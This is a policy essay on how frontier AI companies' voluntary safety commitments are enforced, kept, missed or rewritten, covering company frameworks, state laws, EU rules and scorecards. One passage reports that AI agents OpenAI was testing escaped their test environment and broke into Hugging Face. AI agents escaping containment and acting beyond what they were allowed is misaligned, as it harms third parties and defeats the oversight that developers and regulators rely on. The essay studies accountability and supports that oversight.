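A member that left the Frontier Model Forum would mainly lose access to information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one company finds a way to trick models into explaining how to make a nerve agent, it can warn the others before criminals discover it. This is an excludable benefit, like GIFCT's database. But the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary,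 so a member that keeps a discovery to itself has probably broken no rule. If the group expelled a company, the remaining members would also lose one of only a handful of sources.

### The Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the earlier ones and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. DeepSeek, which soon became one of China's best-known developers, did not sign.

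Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit in February 2025. The companies also promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anyone could check at the deadline whether a company had published its framework. The promise not to develop or deploy a model is far more demanding, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether a model has crossed it. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit where the companies made these promises, gained no power to overrule that judgement.

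Some companies already had frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They generally work the same way. The company tests a new model for abilities such as breaking into computer networks and compares the results with the framework's thresholds. If the model crosses one, the company must add certain safeguards before release, and its leaders decide whether those are good enough. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said one of its coding models was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

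The heavier duties applied to that model because OpenAI's own assessment put it in that category. A company that tests less thoroughly, or sets a slightly higher threshold, may never trigger them. GNI's companies face an outside assessor and a board on which NGOs can block a favourable finding. Under a standalone framework, by contrast, the company writes the rule, supplies most of the evidence, judges its own compliance and can amend the text when it likes.

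### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by law. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

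The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and sets deadlines that an inspector can easily check. A company must give the EU's AI Office a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

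Leaving the code doesn't free a company from the AI Act, which separately requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show this another way. Twitter similarly remained subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could fine companies for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

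### The Paris Call

The newest shared promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, and it isn't entirely clear who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not the missing company. A body enforcing the promises would first need a reliable list of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

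The easiest promise to test is that developers will have a way to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could ask a company's engineers to halt a training run and time them. Few of the other instruments cover unreleased models.

The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed outside testing could call that its existing practice. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has little effect in a country whose authorities have done neither.

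Stanciuc notes that the signatories did not agree on shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no body to receive complaints. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. A company that withdrew would lose only its place on the list of signatories.

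### How California made frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty by making a developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework" liable to a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

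Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will examine every new model before release, and the company releases one they haven't seen. Before 2026 this was at most a broken promise. Now the state's attorney general can sue, and the main evidence would be the framework, the release date and the absence of a report from the biologists. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model hurt anyone. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model mentioned above.

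Enforcing a company's own words gives it a reason to keep them vague, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is harder to sue over than one that names a test and a pass mark. The company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Weakening the standard, one of the four forms of defection, therefore remains legal if the company does it openly and before breaking the existing version.

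*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the general approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, and a legislature that wrote detailed rules too early might lock in bad ones, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state ways to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument for flexible rules is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how well the state can check companies' claims.

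Legislators weakened the bill's oversight and penalties before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and keeping risk assessments of internally used models from the public. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If a company gains $5 million by skipping a test, a $1 million penalty won't deter it even if the penalty is certain, whereas a $600 million fine would deter it even if only one breach in a hundred led to a fine. However, the California penalty applies per violation, so the total could be higher, and a public lawsuit may cost a company more than the penalty.

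The state can learn of a breach in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They must provide anonymous channels for employees to report dangers and may not retaliate against those who do. At Peach Bottom, employees of an outside contractor told the regulator what inspectors had missed. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

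Outsiders will see little of this, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, but it will anonymize and combine them, much as GNI does with its case studies.

### New York, Illinois and the risk of a federal override

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies can't yet break it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes two other differences from California's law: New York can seek up to $3 million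 for a repeat violation, and its regulators can write detailed rules without new legislation. The higher penalty for repeat violations is a small version of the graduated sanctions Ostrom found in lasting institutions.

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as the first to require third-party audits. Audits address the biggest gap in the California model, where the state relies largely on what companies and their employees report. GNI's experience suggests that much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what the company may withhold.

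All three laws may not last. KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws under an executive order. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a draft bill in Congress by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would adopt the states' approach nationally and displace other state law. The bill might preserve the duty to follow a published framework, but it could also change who enforces that duty and how large the penalties are.

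### Consumer protection law

A company that breaks a promise can also face legal action under laws that are not specific to AI. If it falsely tells customers that it tests every model under strict control, the statement may be deceptive even if the promise was voluntary.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a demand for information in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its heading. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone's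 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could affect OpenAI much more than a $1 million penalty.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to find a breach, even with legal powers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and blog posts, and withheld details of other incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on either account. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, which gives a company little reason to look harder for incidents.

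The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states also seeking information about the breach.

Private groups are also using California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so this route matters to outsiders who think the state is too slow. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

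At the federal level, the FTC polices deceptive business practices and enforces antitrust law. It can demand documents and testimony without first showing that anyone broke the law, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Specific promises are again riskier for a company than vague ones, because the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

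### Testing before release in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

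Under such a framework alone, a company doesn't need the government's approval to release a model. Federal testers may find a dangerous capability that the company's own tests missed, but the company decides what to do about it unless the government uses some other legal power. Google and Mozilla, by contrast, can reject a certificate authority under their own published rules.

### Instruments and powers

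| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can find a breach | Who decides | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary, and the administration behind them has left office | Anyone, for missing reports | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary membership | Staff and other members | No published judge | No published penalty |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Anyone, for a missing framework | Each company | Bad publicity |
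| Companies' own frameworks | Voluntary unless a law applies | Mostly the company | The company | None, unless a law applies |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | EU AI Office | European Commission, under the Act | Closer scrutiny and penalties under the Act |
| Paris Call | Voluntary and open to new signatories | No appointed checker | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | EU AI Office | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Withdrawal from the market, or 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
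| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State agencies, employees and watchdogs | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State regulators | A court, if the attorney general sues | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois AI Safety Act | Enacted in mid-2026 | Third-party auditors | State authorities and courts | Civil penalties |
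| Consumer protection law | In force, with cases and inquiries under way | FTC, states and private plaintiffs | Courts and the FTC | Court-ordered changes and loss of profits |
| US pre-release testing | Voluntary | Federal testers | The company | Bad publicity, unless another law applies |

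## How frontier AI companies have kept, missed and rewritten their promises

The voluntary commitments have no appointed monitor, so outsiders have had to judge compliance mainly from what the companies publish. Academics and campaign groups have given most companies low marks. A low mark can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it.

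### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases. The disagreements came partly from the commitments' vague wording, and a consortium trying to punish a company under the same wording would face similar disagreements.

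The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it signed only in July 2024 and had less time than the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies don't make models that produce either and mostly got their points automatically.

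The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Members of Responsible Care, by contrast, tended to be dirtier than other chemical companies. The scores can't show whether joining the Forum made any company more careful, though, because the commitments suit large developers like its members much better than companies that mostly use other people's models. Membership was also almost enough by itself to earn a point on an indicator about sharing information on risks, which explains about 3 points of the 33-point gap.

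### When silence means a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with a low score may have done the work in private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories for their own accounts, and six replied. Their answers contained more evidence of testing and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

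How much a missing document proves depends on the promise:

- **Public reports.** Publication is the promise here, so a missing report is a breach. Even OpenAI lost points for how it reported its model's limitations and appropriate uses.
- **Rewards for reporting flaws.** A secret reward scheme would attract no reports, so the eight companies that scored nothing probably didn't have one for their AI.
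- **Security of model weights.** A company has good reason to hide the details from thieves. But Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for insider threats, so the others could probably have said at least that much.
- **Sharing information with governments.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, because they had announced agreements with the US government's AI safety institute. Other companies may have shared information confidentially.

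The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung published a framework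 for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full public framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators more than it publishes. It may therefore have an unpublished framework, but that would not keep its Seoul promise to publish one.

Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only in form, with a February 2025 draft that applied to future models. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published a fuller framework in August. The company doesn't appear to have explained the delay in public. The Midas Project noticed the missed date because xAI had set it in writing. But nobody had the power to suspend xAI from the commitments, and it remained a signatory throughout.

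Publishing on time is also a low bar. The Midas Project found shortcomings when it graded the first frameworks, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The best, Anthropic's, got 34 per cent. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its Seoul commitments, which required far less detail than these criteria.

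### The scorecard of summer 2026

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire. The questionnaire helps distinguish work a company hasn't done from work it hasn't disclosed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time in the previous edition.

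Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was existential safety, meaning plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In that area, the Future of Life Institute's printable summary gives the best companies a D+ and six of the nine an F. The companies did much better at sharing information, where the top grade was a B+.

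A company could fairly object that the Institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI, and that each expert decided how to weigh the evidence. The individual grades are also confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. More importantly for enforcement, the experts graded companies against their own standards of adequate safety rather than against each company's promises. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its F isn't evidence that it broke them.

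But when the Institute compared some promises with later conduct, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger limit. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. The four include the three companies with the best safety grades, and these pledges were their most demanding promises.

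### Google's late safety report

Google promised in the White House commitments to publish a report for each significant new model. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available without a model card, the document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a longer technical report at the end of April.

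Google answered that the model was still an experimental release, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

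If Google is right about the tests, it tested the model but disclosed the results late. A report can't help people decide whether to use a model if they are already using it. The dispute was over what counts as a "release", because Google called the model experimental while offering it to the public. A consortium could prevent the same dispute by counting a model as released on the first day that ordinary users get access, whatever the company calls it. California's law now requires a report by the time a company deploys a new frontier model.

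### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version still requires safeguards for high-risk models, but OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The duty therefore depends partly on what competitors do. OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only after confirming that the danger had really changed, publicly admitting that it was making the adjustment, and judging that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

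The clause is defensible because, if a rival has already made a dangerous capability freely available, strict safeguards at OpenAI may prevent little harm and drive away customers. The requirement to announce an adjustment also gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it usually can't see all of them. OpenAI's leaders, who are under the most commercial pressure, could also make the final decision, because they can overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending that power.

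### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. In October 2024 the company listed several of its own breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either fault. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that the old rule was too strict.

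In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, a security standard for protecting its more dangerous models. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and didn't cite competition. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have changed the rule to match the security it could achieve.

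The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it will follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

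Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of its recommendations for the industry. For AI that greatly speeds up AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and report on its progress. It could keep all of these promises and still be unable to stop such a theft.

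Anthropic attributes the change to competition, which it calls "a collective action problem". It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. But it also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the duty before having to fall behind because of it. The change was a little less abrupt than it appears in Anthropic's summary, because the 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

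Reactions were mixed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considered it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the wider retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost", and the Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

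At least one revision tightened the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic therefore has less control over who examines it than GNI members, who choose their own assessors from an approved list.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

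Under the new policy, Anthropic treats AI research as dangerously automated if it observes AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or expects it to. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR reviewed the unredacted version of that part of the report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

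On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company for leaving something important out of a prospectus, but it faces no such liability for updating a voluntary policy slowly. Securities law may therefore have led Anthropic to disclose this sooner than the safety policy alone would have.

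Anthropic kept its promise to seek outside scrutiny, and METR's review is better scrutiny than most companies allow. But Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models, so METR couldn't pass them on. The public knows that Anthropic expects to cross the threshold but can't check the forecasts behind that judgement.

### Who imposed a cost

| Change | Old duty | New duty | Was competition the stated reason? |
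|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test every three months | Test every six months | No, it wanted to avoid rushed tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models with medium risk or lower after safeguards | Safeguards for high-risk models, adjustable if a rival lacks them | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guard against all but highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Sophisticated insiders excluded too | No |
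| Anthropic, February 2026 | Reduce its own risks whatever rivals do | Follow its own plan, and the stricter one only if rivals do | Yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has announced no penalty for any of them. They still meet its requirement to publish safety guidelines, because the Forum doesn't require the guidelines to stay as strict as they were. The companies best placed to object had also weakened their own promises. The situation was similar at GIFCT, where several founding companies had cut safety staff when X did.

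The consequences came instead from researchers and journalists who criticised the companies, legislators who signed letters and employees who resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November 2026, on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Such criticism may affect recruitment and sales, but it didn't lead any of the companies to restore an old promise.

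### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend heavily on employees who will talk to them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company didn't describe the violations in detail.

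The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also told OpenAI's oversight groups that the company's handling of the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

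Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and permission to speak to an evaluator doesn't cover everything an employee knows. But even if the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which disclosures were allowed, so their former colleagues have to guess which conversations are safe. Some will probably tell an evaluator less than they are allowed to.

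The legal protection for employees doesn't fully solve this. California's law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The engineers who exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom went to a regulator. A consortium that relied on private evaluators could require each company to agree in advance what its staff may discuss, and to let an independent person review any dismissal connected with an evaluation.

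### Promises kept and releases delayed

Companies have also kept promises, sometimes when nobody could have forced them to. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished building an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It had promised that the method would be at least as good as the combined efforts of its outside testers. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

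Delays are more informative because a company that delays can lose customers. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. The extra testing time mattered more than it would have for an ordinary chatbot because OpenAI couldn't undo the release.

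The largest recent example came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to make its model weights harder to steal and to make its models follow human intentions and values more reliably. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

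Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, as it promised in September. He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days.

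Amodei called the delay proactive, and no safety incident triggered it. Anthropic's current policy allows the company to pause but doesn't require it to. The delay therefore went beyond Anthropic's written duties, and nobody could enforce it if the company decided to end it early.

The delay may not have been very costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay, but investors evidently didn't expect six weeks to ruin the company's position. They might react differently to a six-month pause, especially if a rival released a better model during it.

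## What the record predicts for frontier AI under competition

When Anthropic delayed training its next model, no rival had promised to do the same. Whether companies will keep making such sacrifices probably depends on five factors that also varied among the earlier cases: what a member would lose by leaving, how easily a breach can be detected, who judges it, how much a company gains by defecting, and which outsiders can impose a penalty.

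| Group | Value of membership | Detection | Judge | Gain from defecting | Outside backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Useful to small platforms, less so to large ones | Public documents and staff searches | A board of competitors | Savings on moderation | Online safety regulators in some countries |
| GNI | Low to moderate | About eight cases every few years | A mixed board | Fewer conflicts with governments | Partial, through laws such as the Digital Services Act |
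| DTSP | Low, since the framework is free | Self-assessment | None published | Savings on moderation | Online safety regulators in some countries |
| Certificate authorities | Browsers' trust is essential | Public logs and incident reports | Browser makers | Fewer complaints from customers | Browser makers |
| Nuclear operators | High, through insurance and peer pressure | Frequent inspections | INPO, with other utilities | Savings on staff and maintenance | The NRC and the insurer |
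| Frontier AI | Shared threat information and some reputation | Poor for unreleased models | Mostly the company itself | A lead over rivals | Courts and regulators in California and the EU |

Frontier AI looks much like GIFCT in its membership, how violations are detected and who judges them, but a company has far more to gain by defecting. If holding back a model costs a company 100, instead of the 10 that compliance cost in the earlier example, membership would have to be worth at least 100 to deter the company from defecting, even if it were sure to be punished. Nothing the Frontier Model Forum offers seems likely to be worth that much to Google or OpenAI.

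The last column is more encouraging, because California can sue a company that ignores its own safety framework and the European Commission can order a model off the market. GIFCT had nothing comparable when X cut its moderators. Six cases are too few to show which of the five features matters most, but they do suggest looking to governments for enforcement.

### The case for expecting failure

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can evidently believe in both the potential valuation and the risks, and still keep building AI.

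Competition also moves faster than any procedure consortia have used. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead, and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would use up between two-thirds and all of it. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted would use up about 15 per cent. GNI's special review lasts 120 days by default, so a company could lose or gain first place before its review ended.

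Outsiders can't see much of the conduct that matters. A company can use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before the public knows the model exists.

Finally, as at GIFCT, the companies that understand a breach best have little reason to punish conduct that they may want to repeat.

These problems make one another worse. Slow procedures would still deter companies if the eventual penalty exceeded the gain from breaking a commitment, and a large gain would be less dangerous if rivals could see a breach at once. Frontier AI combines slow procedures, small penalties and poor visibility, and there may be no later chance to punish a company that wins decisively. On this view, companies will keep voluntary commitments only as long as doing so requires little sacrifice.

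### A race with a single finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can produce this result even among teams that all want to avoid a disaster. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

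A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by choosing less than s − 0.2. Winning is then worth almost s − 0.2 to the rival, while losing is worth (1 − enmity) × s. The rival will therefore undercut the leader unless

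enmity × s ≤ 0.2, or s ≤ 0.2/enmity.

At an enmity of 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. At full enmity, with the teams' skill unchanged, it can maintain only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

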